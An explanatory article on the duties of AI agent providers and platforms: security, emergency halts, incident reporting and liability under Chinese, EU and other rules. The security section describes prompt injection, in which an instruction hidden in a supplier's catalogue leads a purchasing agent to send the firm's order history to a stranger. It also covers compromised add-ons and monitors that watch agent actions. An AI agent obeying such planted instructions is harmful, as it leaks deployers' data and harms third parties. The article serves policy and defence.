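# Duties of AI agent providers and distribution platforms: security, emergency halts, incident reports and responsibility

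## AI agents and the firms that stand behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps with limited human supervision. Businesses use agents to write software and run parts of their operations, and individuals use them for everyday chores. Because agents act on other systems by sending messages, running code, placing orders and moving money, their mistakes can affect people who never chose to use them. Lawmakers and scholars have therefore begun to ask what the firms that build, host and distribute agents owe to everyone else.

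The discussion covers four duties. Securing an agent means keeping attackers from taking it over and limiting its powers to what the task needs. Halting means interrupting a running agent, or the service that offers it, when it becomes dangerous. Reporting means telling an authority or other firms about incidents (events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did) and about risks that could spread. Answering for harm means paying for the damage an agent has done, repairing it or accepting a penalty. All four duties would be fairly simple if one firm made and sold the whole product, but an agent usually has several firms behind it, which causes much of the difficulty.

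### How an agent works

AI agents have no single agreed definition, as Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, acknowledges in its research on how people use them. It adds that the technology keeps changing. Many of the most sophisticated agents of a year earlier ran as a single conversation, while some systems now combine several agents and work for hours on their own. Still, the definitions in use mostly agree. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents as systems that independently take actions towards complex goals with only limited human oversight. A Chinese policy document of May 2026, which is guidance rather than law, lists their features as perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Execution separates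 agents from earlier chatbots, which Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes as simple question-and-answer machines.

Suppose an office manager tells an agent to reorder printer paper. The agent's program sends the instruction and a list of available tools to a large language model (an AI model that generates text). The model returns a text request to look up the stock list. The program runs the lookup and sends the result back to the model, which then returns a request to search the stationer's catalogue. The program runs that search too, and the loop continues until it has placed the order, paid with the company card and emailed a confirmation. A chatbot given the same instruction would have written a paragraph about where to buy paper, and the manager would have had to place the order.

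The model itself never interacts directly with the stationer in this loop. The legal scholar Perez (2026) stresses in *The Law of Stop* that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it, and that program can act only because it holds passwords, keys and accounts. So an agent is always more than a model. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) treat it as a model, an execution loop and tools, which may include a browser, a telephone line or a place to run code.

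Agents vary widely in how much freedom they have. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the human, from solution autonomy, which the agent has. For example, a manager decides that the office needs paper, and the agent selects the shop, brand and quantity, and may bring in other agents to help. Some products only propose an action and wait for a person to approve it, while others run continuously unless someone overrides them. People who approve suggestions all day tend to stop reading them, which weakens approval as a safeguard. Reed and colleagues expect employers to counter this danger through training and better procedures.

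### The chain of parties

A model provider trains or runs the model behind the paper order. An agent provider combines that model with instructions and tools and offers the result to customers. A cloud host runs the servers. The stationer's ordering system and the card company are tool or service providers. The manager's firm found the agent in an online marketplace, which makes the marketplace a distribution platform. The firm is the deployer, since it puts the agent to work for its own purposes, and the manager is the user. If the agent emails a stranger by mistake or overwhelms a small supplier with orders, that stranger or supplier is an affected third party.

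One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic is both the model provider and the agent provider for Claude Code, its programming agent. Authors also use these terms differently. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the firm that adapts a model to a particular use. The European Union's AI Act (in force since August 2024, with duties that apply in stages) uses the word for the party that puts a system to use, and it has that meaning below. Chocron and colleagues use "operator" for the party that both builds the agent and puts it to use.

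| Party | What it can see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text going into and out of its model, and the customer account behind it | The model's answers, for one account or for everyone |
| Agent provider | The agent's design; its live activity only if the provider also runs it | The service it runs; often not copies that customers run themselves |
| Cloud host | The servers it rents out and their traffic | Those servers, though the customer may restart the program elsewhere |
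| Tool or service provider | Requests that reach its own service | The agent's access to that one service |
| Distribution platform | The listing, whatever the agent provider submitted, and complaints | The listing; installed copies may keep running |
| Deployer | The task, the permissions it granted, and changes in its own systems | The agent's accounts, keys and tools, and the program if the deployer runs it |
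| User | The instruction and whatever the agent displays | The current task, if the product has a stop control |
| Affected third party | The harm, and traces in its own records | Nothing in the agent; at most, contact with its own systems |

Each party in the table can see only part of the system and stop only part of it. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes the same division from an engineering perspective, in which the cloud provider hosts the runtime, the model provider controls the model, tool providers expose their own interfaces, and the application owner supplies code and sensitive data. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) states more generally that a party can usually see and control only what it directly manages.

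Outsiders most easily overrate the position of the model provider. It has the strongest power to intervene of any firm in the chain. Chocron and colleagues write that once it had identified an account, it could warn the customer or slow, suspend or end the service. But it sees only what crosses its API, the interface through which customers' programs call the model, and not the tools, the agent's surroundings or the effects on the outside world. Chocron and colleagues assume that its logs at least tie each call to a session and an account. That seems safe for accounts but less so for sessions, because Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to group separate API requests into sessions of agent activity. A model provider may therefore have all the text that led to a bad purchase without knowing that it came from the same session.

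A third party, such as a supplier overwhelmed by automated orders, can see the requests and the accounts that sent them, but nothing in its records identifies the model provider or the session. It can block the traffic, but it can't easily find anyone to ask for further action.

Requiring the parties to tell each other what they know would help, though less than one might hope. Reed and colleagues give reasons why information about risks does not reach firms further down the chain. Firms keep it as a commercial secret. A firm may also have created a risk without noticing, or the risk may arise only when components from different firms interact, so nobody can disclose it before the agent runs. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly point out that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that depend on a particular combination of agent design, tools and surroundings.

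That does not justify placing every duty on the deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that some safeguards work better upstream. In their example, changing a model once to prevent it from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable than adding a separate filter to every agent built on it. Agent providers also depend on model providers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that applications built around one model's quirks can be costly to move to another, so if a model provider cuts off an agent provider, all of that firm's customers may be left without a working product for some time.

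Reed and colleagues borrow a test from the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who argue that it makes sense to hold a party accountable only if it has knowledge and control at the same time. The deployer comes closest to meeting this test because it knows the task and controls the agent's access, but it is often the party that understands the model least. The paper-buying firm, for example, knows how much paper it needs but not under what conditions the model misreads a quantity.

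### Why rules for content fit actions badly

Many rules for AI output were written with text and images in mind. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, set out a typical response. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating it, stop transmitting it and remove it, and must then correct the fault, for instance by training the model further. Perez reads the Chinese instruments as built for information control. This response works reasonably well for an unlawful paragraph, but much less well when an agent has mistakenly ordered 400 boxes of paper instead of four.

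The order is a well-formed request from a valid account, so there is no illegal content to discover. It is wrong only in relation to what the manager wanted. Sometimes no single step is wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine for a month. The model found suppliers and stocked what employees asked for. It also repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts on request, and the business lost money. The fault lay in the series of decisions, so a search for one bad output would have missed it. Monitoring whole sequences does better, at least in tests. Perez cites work by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened.

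Stopping generation prevents the model from producing further output, including instructions to tools, but the program may still carry out the instructions it already has. Halting those depends mostly on cutting transmission, which here means blocking the request between the agent's program and the stationer before the stationer accepts it, rather than keeping a post from its readers. There may be very little time to do this. In one scenario in Perez, an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations.

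Removal fits worst of all, because nobody can delete a payment the way a platform deletes a post. Somebody has to reverse the payment, which requires the cooperation of whoever received the money. Perez counts at least six places where someone can halt a running agent, from the model down to the power supply, but a halt at any of them does not undo sent messages or completed orders. Deleting the agent's output may even make matters worse, since the text of the order is evidence of what went wrong.

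The contrast between content and actions has limits. Words can also do irreversible harm, as families allege in wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT. An agent that writes emails also produces content, so content rules still apply. But actions are easier to regulate in one respect, because they pass through an ordinary program before they take effect. A firm can make that program refuse large payments or wait for approval, and can revoke its keys, whatever the model produces. Rules for agents can therefore do more to prevent harm than content rules usually try to do, and they need to, because less can be done afterwards. It is unclear how many firms have built such checks, but Perez, drawing on a survey of agent security by Su and colleagues, says that many deployed agents lack sandboxing (running in a sealed-off environment) or any means of rolling back a change.

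### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Duties to report often extend to "systemic risks", and the phrase has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

In its broad sense, which comes from financial supervision, a systemic risk is a risk of harm spreading across many users, firms or services. Reed and colleagues describe how agents could produce it. Agents from different firms may run on similar models trained on overlapping data, and so settle on the same strategy without any agreement between their owners. If a thousand investment agents sell the same shares at once, for example, the market may fall sharply. Many agents may also depend on the same few cloud and model providers, so that one failure disables them all. Other failures emerge from agents interacting with each other, and the existing tools of financial supervision, designed around human failure, do not address them. Reed and colleagues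 overstate the novelty when they write that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional, since bank runs can happen without coordination, but their point about the speed and strength of correlated behaviour among agents still holds. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, non-binding guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, likewise puts systemic and multi-agent risks under one heading.

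EU law defines systemic risk more narrowly. Under the AI Act's definition, which is in force, the risk must stem from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. A voluntary code of practice for the providers of such models lists four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

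From here on, "systemic risk" has the broad meaning unless the text names the EU's term. The two meanings overlap, since the code also directs providers to consider coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems. But the EU's term applies to the model and its capabilities. Many purchasing agents acting alike, all built on a cheap, unremarkable model, could empty a supplier's warehouse or jam a payment service without posing a systemic risk in the EU's sense.

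## Which rules apply to agent providers today

Agent providers today must mostly follow rules that lawmakers wrote for other purposes. China is extending its rules on online content to agents, the EU applies a general law on AI models and systems, and other governments regulate either the most powerful models or chatbots that imitate people. A firm that sells a purchasing agent may fall under several of these laws, even though they contain almost nothing about purchasing.

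### "Stop generation, stop transmission"

This wording comes from China, and the "stop transmission" part is older than generative AI. The Chinese Measures on internet information services, in force since 2000, require a website operator that finds plainly prohibited material on its site to stop transmitting it at once, keep a record and tell the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other departments extended this duty to AI in Article 14 of the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023. They added "stop generation" before "stop transmission" because a chatbot provider produces text as well as passing it on.

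As described earlier, the first part of Article 14 requires providers to respond to illegal content by stopping its generation and transmission, removing it and correcting the cause. They must also report to the responsible authority.

The second part applies when a provider discovers that a user is using the service for illegal activities. Within the limits of the law and its contract, the provider must warn the user, restrict functions, or suspend or end the service. It must also keep the records and report.

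The second part of Article 14 is more useful for agents. Suppose a fraudster has an agent send false invoices to hundreds of small firms. Each invoice may look ordinary, but the activity is illegal, and suspending the account stops the agent from sending more. However, this part applies only when a user is breaking the law. The manager whose agent ordered 400 boxes of paper has broken no law, so neither part of Article 14 covers that mistake. When an agent is hijacked, somebody is certainly breaking the law, but it is debatable whether a person who plants instructions in a web page is a "user" of the agent that reads them.

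A regulator could argue that an agent's requests to its tools are also generated text, so blocking them counts as stopping generation. The remedy would then cover the agent's actions, but the trigger would still be illegal content.

Article 14 applies to providers, which the Measures define to include firms that offer generative AI through an API. Both the model provider and the agent provider can therefore fall under it. A marketplace that only lists other firms' agents does not clearly count as a provider. The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a purchasing agent that a company builds for its own staff.

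### China's rules on human-like services

A second set of binding Chinese rules, the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services, has been in force since 15 July 2026. Five departments led by the CAC published them in April, as 星岛头条's *AI拟人化管理办法7.15实施 豆包及通义千问同日下线智能体功能* (2026) reported. The Measures cover AI companions, virtual partners and similar products. They are not a law on agents, although several Chinese companies closed "agent" features on the day they took effect.

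The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication and that provide sustained emotional interaction. "Sustained" seems to be a late addition. The lawyers 贾 and 龙 (2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, quoted the December 2025 draft as referring only to emotional interaction, a term they thought might need further clarification. The final wording is narrower, but not much clearer. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 宋 and 温 (2026), in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*, that people understand "emotion" differently and that nobody can yet say how much of it brings a service under the rules.

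Huang Wenhong of the China Center for Information Industry Development, a state research institute, summarised providers' duties in 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026). Providers must not flatter users excessively, encourage emotional dependence or use emotional manipulation to push people into unreasonable decisions. They may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners. They must also recognise high-risk situations, including extreme emotions and major financial loss, calm the user and intervene where necessary. Xue thinks the service provider carries most of the responsibility for preventing harm. For example, if a user who has passed an age check behaves like a child, the provider has to check again.

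The duty to intervene over a major financial loss is the closest to the concerns about agents, but it covers what happens to a user during a relationship with a human-like service. A purchasing agent that empties a company's account is a different kind of product. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told 科技日报 that task agents such as customer service bots and work assistants fall outside the Measures because they involve no sustained emotional interaction.

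This division works for products that fall clearly on one side. It is less convincing for a general assistant that books train tickets but also remembers a user's family troubles and chats about them. Such a product may well need to comply, at least for those personal conversations.

Companies reacted to the uncertainty by closing features. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of China's main AI apps, moved to disable custom human-like agents. Tencent's Yuanbao had dropped a similar feature on 30 June. Xue attributes the closures to the cost of compliance and to the vague boundary, which made suspending the whole feature safer than guessing. Many of these "agents" were characters that users had given a personality and a memory. The Chinese word for agent, 智能体, covers both these characters and programs that act through tools, so Chinese figures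 on agents need careful reading. One such figure comes from 星岛头条, which reported the Shanghai internet regulator's removal of more than 14,000 non-compliant agents in a campaign against abuses of AI. The regulator announced the figure before the new Measures took effect, which shows that Chinese authorities did not need them to order large-scale removals.

### The Implementation Opinions of May 2026

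On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued the Implementation Opinions, which are specifically about agents. They are policy guidance and are not legally binding. Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) translates the CAC's explanation of them.

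In Sinocism's translation, the Opinions also define agents as an important form of AI products and services. This wording suggests that China's rules on AI services, including Article 14, already apply to agents, even without a separate law for them.

High-risk fields such as healthcare and public safety are to have mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk fields regulate themselves, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. The light treatment of low-risk fields fits the Chinese document's other goal of reaching 70% use of agents across major industries by 2027. Recall fits poorly with an agent that runs on the provider's own servers, since the provider can simply withdraw it. It would be more useful for copies that customers run themselves, but also much harder to carry out.

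The three departments also sort decisions into those only the user may take, those the agent may take once the user has authorised it, and those the agent may take by itself. In the paper example, the firm might let only the manager change the card limit, require approval for orders above a certain sum, and leave the choice of brand to the agent. This is a more practical way to regulate agents than classifying whole products as safe or dangerous, because the same purchasing agent can take both trivial and serious decisions. But it depends on someone sorting the decisions sensibly for each product.

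Under the policy, as Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* describes it, developers should become better at detecting improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. They should also protect agents against data poisoning (corrupting the data a system relies on), manipulated algorithms and other weaknesses. The first duty has a better trigger and final step than Article 14. Improper behaviour can include a lawful but mistaken purchase, and recovery can include cancelling that purchase, which deleting content would not do.

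The Opinions are less clear about responsibility. They state that users should know what an agent has decided on its own and should keep the final say. After a bad purchase, the provider could argue that the manager had the final say, and the manager could reply that the provider should have detected and blocked the order. If the agent was allowed to make the purchase on its own, the manager may not have known about it until the goods arrived.

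Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal rules may create administrative penalties. The Measures on human-like services are formal rules, but the Opinions are not, so an authority cannot fine a firm merely for departing from the Opinions. It can still use them as a guide when it applies binding rules, and Chinese firms have good reason to take a joint document from three powerful departments seriously. Some commentators treat the Opinions as binding law. City News Service calls them "regulations", Outlook India writes that "the rules require" certain things of developers, and some secondary accounts describe them as enforceable from 15 July 2026, a date that applies to the Measures.

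### No dedicated Chinese law on agents yet

As of October 2026, China was still planning a binding law specifically for agents. Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* reported that the government promises specific rules for agents, along with broader AI legislation, in its digital development strategy for 2026 to 2030. The State Council also called for faster work on AI law in its 2026 legislative plan, as China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes. No known published CAC draft would require agent providers and distribution platforms to stop generation, cut transmission and deal with systemic risks. For now, such duties can only come from extending existing rules.

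The most important step towards binding rules is a mandatory national standard, *Basic Requirements for the Security of Agent Applications*, which is still being drafted. The national standards authority approved the project in July 2026 under number 20263116-Q-252. The standard will cover agents offered to the public. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026) lists the risks it addresses as data leaks, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and departure from the user's intent. The last of these would include the case of the 400 boxes. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, is leading the drafting with a standards institute and the national computer emergency response centre. They have to turn broad safety principles into requirements that a laboratory can test.

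In China, a mandatory technical standard has a similar practical effect to a law, because the Standardization Law, which is in force, prohibits firms from selling or providing products and services that fail to meet mandatory standards. The CAC is also revising the internet information Measures of 2000. Article 10 of its July 2026 draft, published in 国家网信办's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), would require every internet information service to meet the mandatory standards for network products and services. Services would also need approval from the telecoms authority before they start. In 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), law professor Wang Limei counts agents among these services. If the final text supports her reading, an agent provider could need both official approval and a product that meets the new standard.

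A separate draft from China's cybersecurity standards committee covers how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) describes it as part of a move beyond controls on content and training data. The committee closed its consultation on 12 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026). Even in final form, the draft would be a practice guide, which recommends methods but does not require them.

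Device makers already face stricter rules. On 6 November 2026 the MIIT published an administrative notice on phones, tablets and wearables that come with agents. The notice has been issued, not just drafted, and repeats the May definition of an agent word for word. According to the summary in IT之家's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配*, agent developers must check that their product works properly with each device, including its permissions, security and task execution, and show users the list of tested devices. App stores have related duties, such as removing agents that have not passed these checks.

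The MIIT can enforce the notice on hardware because devices need a network access permit, and testing the built-in agent is part of the permit process. Manufacturers that want to add or upgrade an agent on phones they have already sold must first give the ministry a plan covering the timing, the users affected, security and protection against fraud. After the update they must submit a report, and they may officially offer the service only once the ministry has had experts assess it. This procedure is demanding for an ordinary consumer product and comes close to requiring a licence for each major update. It does not apply to agents that people use through a website on an ordinary computer.

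Under the notice, an agent also may not force its way into an app whose developer has not agreed by electronic signature, even if the user has given permission. This settles the kind of dispute that OhmyNews' *국가 표준 신원코드, 휴대폰 출고 단계부터 심는다* reports from December 2025, when WeChat and Alipay blocked a phone with ByteDance's Doubao agent that tried to use them by reading the screen and imitating taps. The rule protects third-party services from unwanted automation, but it also lets a dominant app keep competitors' agents out.

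On 4 November 2026, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, published a voluntary pact on agents that no regulator can enforce as law. They promise risk assessments, monitoring during operation and an automatic cut-off for abnormal behaviour, according to 联合早报's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026).

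Half a year after the Opinions on agents, however, a Chinese agency was still framing the dangers of AI largely as dangerous output. On 26 November the National Data Bureau, the agency for data policy, published a draft opinion that would ask AI firms to set up emergency procedures and complaint channels, and would count reasonable precautions in a firm's favour when authorities or courts decide on liability. But the clause, as IT之家's *国家数据局：建立人工智能企业输出的风险防控机制，支持和鼓励为数据付费* reproduces it, is mainly about what AI firms must not generate, such as content that threatens national security.

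To turn Article 14's "stop generation, stop transmission" into an emergency duty for agents, lawmakers would have to make dangerous behaviour the trigger instead of illegal content, extend the duty to distribution platforms, and decide what should happen to actions already under way. The May Opinions offer ideas about the trigger and actions under way, but create no power to penalise a firm that ignores them.

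### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to AI agents through its rules for general-purpose AI models and its rules for AI systems, though it never uses the term "AI agent". An agent nearly always involves both a general-purpose model and an AI system.

The model rules bind the model provider and have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and give the firms that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Providers of models with systemic risk in the EU's narrow sense must also test the model, reduce those risks, protect it against theft or tampering, and track and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A firm that only adds instructions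 and tools to somebody else's model does not normally become a model provider. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, a firm becomes one only if it modifies the model substantially, and the usual threshold is about a third of the original training compute.

The system rules apply to the assembled agent. The Act defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and works out from its inputs how to produce outputs, including decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. An agent that places orders fits this definition. The provider's duties depend on the agent's intended purpose. If that purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, the provider has extensive duties on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. Buying paper is not on the list, so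 the paper agent's provider would mainly have to avoid prohibited practices and, if the agent talks directly to people, make sure they know they are dealing with AI.

This approach suits products with one job, but many agents have no fixed job. The same office agent can buy paper and rank job applicants. The Act deals with this partly by treating a deployer as the provider, with the provider's duties, if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. A firm that uses an agent to buy paper could therefore take on these duties by having it rank job applicants. The firm would have little chance of meeting them, since it did not build the agent and cannot inspect the model. The original agent provider would have to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its product. It therefore has an incentive to exclude these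 uses in its terms, whatever its customers do in practice.

It makes sense to have separate rules for models and systems because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, some safeguards work better upstream, while some risks appear only when a model is combined with tools and placed in a particular environment. But most agents fall into the lightly regulated part of the system rules, even if they can spend money or delete files, because the high-risk list is based on the field a system works in rather than how much it can do without human approval.

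The duties for high-risk agents also won't apply for some time. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them, so the dates in many older guides are wrong.

| Applies from | Rules | Meaning for agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including harmful manipulation | Cover every agent, whatever its purpose |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models | Cover the model; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
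| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to enforce the model rules; duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | Cover the model provider, and agents that talk directly to people |
| 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 | High-risk duties for the listed uses | Cover, for example, an agent for hiring |
| 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 | High-risk duties for AI in products under EU safety law | Cover an agent that performs a safety function in such a product |

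### Korea, Vietnam and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, though the government is holding back on fines for at least the first year. The act requires firms to tell people when they use generative or high-impact AI, adds safety duties for high-impact uses, and requires risk management for models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It has no separate rules for agents. According to the column in OhmyNews, Korea also has no court precedents or common industry rules for agents.

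The column's best example is Pickle, a Korean app that makes phone bookings and deals with public offices for its users. Pickle collects their usernames and passwords for services such as Naver and the government portal, because Korea has no system for giving an agent limited authority. In November 2026 it opened a connection to the messaging service KakaoTalk and suspended it within a day, reportedly because it had not agreed on access with Kakao beforehand. The company has also apologised for making calls without prior approval and for not disclosing in some calls that the caller was an AI. The columnist argues that without rules, platforms can only block agents and start-ups can only collect passwords. The firms could also negotiate access, but Pickle's case shows why a start-up might not wait for an agreement.

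Vietnam's general AI law has been in force since 1 March 2026, with longer deadlines for systems that were already in operation. It sorts AI systems into three levels of risk and includes duties to deal with serious incidents. Like the EU's law, it covers agents as AI systems and has no separate category based on their ability to act.

California has two relevant laws, both in force since 1 January 2026. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, and the largest of them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that users are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for suicidal users. It exempts bots used only for customer service or productivity, much as the Chinese Measures leave out task agents. A small company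 that builds a purchasing agent on another firm's model would normally fall outside both California laws.

New York has a similar gap. Its RAISE Act, which has been enacted but does not apply until 1 January 2027, also targets developers of the most powerful models. Another state law, in force since November 2025, covers AI companions. Agent providers that neither train such models nor offer companions must rely on general law to determine their duties.

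As of autumn 2026, the United States had no federal statute specifically on AI agents. General laws still apply, including the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and the law against unauthorised access to computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, is working on voluntary standards for agents. Meanwhile, companies are setting their own limits on agents. According to OhmyNews, Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent, and United Airlines prohibits bookings by other firms' agents. Such measures protect the businesses that take them but do little for a small supplier without lawyers or the technical means to keep agents out.

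## Security duties before release and during operation

Most of the detailed security requirements for purchasing agents come from guidance, drafts and voluntary standards. These documents largely agree that a careful firm tests the agent before release, gives it only the access its task needs, requires human approval for some actions and monitors the agent while it runs, and that an outsider then checks that all this happens. They differ more on whether anyone is obliged to do it.

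### How agents go wrong

An agent reads much text that its owner did not write. The paper-buying agent reads catalogue pages, supplier emails and delivery notes, and its program passes all of this to the model as text, along with the manager's instruction. Models do not reliably distinguish that instruction from the other text. If someone has hidden an instruction in a catalogue page, the model may treat it as part of the job and, for example, have the program send the firm's order history to a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and no known training method prevents it completely. Tests before release can measure how often an agent follows planted instructions, but limits on its powers are needed to contain the harm when it does.

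The damage an agent can do, through an attack or an ordinary mistake, depends mainly on its permissions. An agent that can use one supplier's account up to a monthly limit can waste no more than that limit each month, but with the finance director's password it can empty the company account. Firms often grant too much access because broad permissions work at once, while narrow ones take time to set up. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became popular in 2026, is an extreme case of broad access. AIIA (2026), a guide from a Chinese AI industry alliance, describes it as having system-level permissions, so that it can run commands, open files and control a browser. The remedy is least privilege, an old rule of computer security that a program should have only the access its task requires.

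Agents also gain new abilities through add-ons that other people write, and a compromised add-on can use whatever access the agent has. Wang Lihong, an official at the CAC, warned that many "skills" for agents like OpenClaw carry security risks, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. Marketplaces can vet the add-ons they list, but the agent provider should also check those it builds in. The deployer can limit add-ons to an approved list. The provider and deployer both have to check again after updates, since a harmless add-on may later change hands.

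Errors can spread between agents even without an attacker. For example, a stock-counting agent might misread a label and report that the office has no paper. The purchasing agent then orders 400 boxes, and a budgeting agent moves money to cover the bill. Testing each agent alone would miss this problem because the last two agents did their jobs properly with false information. The firm therefore has to test the agents together and make the purchasing agent check the stock list directly before placing large orders.

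China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reported that the Chinese government issued its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 in September 2026. According to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo, the framework addresses several of these dangers in agents: excessive permissions, malicious instructions and leaked credentials.

### Testing before release

Singapore's framework of January 2026, the non-binding guidance from IMDA, recommends testing agents both individually and together to check whether they complete their tasks, follow the firm's policies and use their tools correctly. For the paper agent, this could mean placing hundreds of orders in a copy of the stationer's system, some with ambiguous quantities and some with planted instructions, and counting the wrong purchases. A single successful run proves little, because the model may respond differently to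 the same request next time. IMDA also recommends releasing agents gradually, for example by starting with a few users and a few tools.

China's binding rules on assessment apply to human-like services rather than task agents. Under the final Measures, in force since July 2026, a provider that reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must assess its service and send a report to the provincial branch of the CAC. Both thresholds appear in the draft described in Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) and in the Japanese translation of the final Measures by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026).

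Even below the thresholds, a provider must carry out an assessment when it launches a human-like service, adds related functions or changes the service substantially through new technology. Risks to national security or the public interest also trigger the duty, and the regulator can demand an assessment at any time. A start-up with 500 users therefore has to file a report at launch and carry out another assessment once it reaches the thresholds.

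The provider does the assessment itself. It must examine its safety measures, its training data, how it recognises and helps users in crisis, how it protects minors and older people, who uses the service and for how long, how it handles complaints, and whether it has corrected serious problems. The draft also listed arrangements for a human to take over, but the final list leaves them out. Nothing on the list specifically concerns tools, spending limits or planted instructions. That omission makes sense for virtual companions, but the developer of a purchasing agent would learn little from the assessment.

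The planned mandatory standard for agents could fill the gap. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), dated 27 June, gives the drafters 18 months, longer than for any of the other 28 standards in the notice. If they keep to the schedule, the standard will be ready around the end of 2027. It is not yet binding, but 宜 reports that it is to provide a basis for supervision, testing and market access.

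*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives one example of what a laboratory might test. It proposes 55 measures in four areas and combines static evaluation (inspecting an agent without running it), dynamic evaluation (running it) and trials in which testers attack it. The listed authors work at China Mobile, which is leading the work on the mandatory standard, but their proposal is a separate draft for an internet standards body and has no official standing.

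American work on agent standards is voluntary. It began in January 2026, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, asked the public for advice in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The AI Agent Standards Initiative followed in February. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three areas of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. After two rounds of written comments, NIST planned to hold listening sessions from April on what prevents particular sectors from adopting AI.

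Ordinary deployers might benefit most from the security evaluations that NIST develops, partly to let consumers compare products. The paper-buying firm cannot attack five rival agents to see which resists best, but it could read a table of results. The initiative does not require any agent provider to take part in such a comparison.

Customers currently have little published safety evidence with which to compare agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed what developers disclose about 30 prominent agents and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the underlying model. Firms may test without publishing the results, and the index does not cover products released since. But a deployer cannot rely on tests it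 has never seen, and evaluations of the model alone would not reveal that an agent's program accepts orders of any size.

### Permissions and human approval

Permissions are the most dependable of these safeguards. If the program rejects every order above ten boxes and the agent cannot change that limit, an order for 400 boxes will fail even if the agent follows a hidden instruction in a catalogue to place it.

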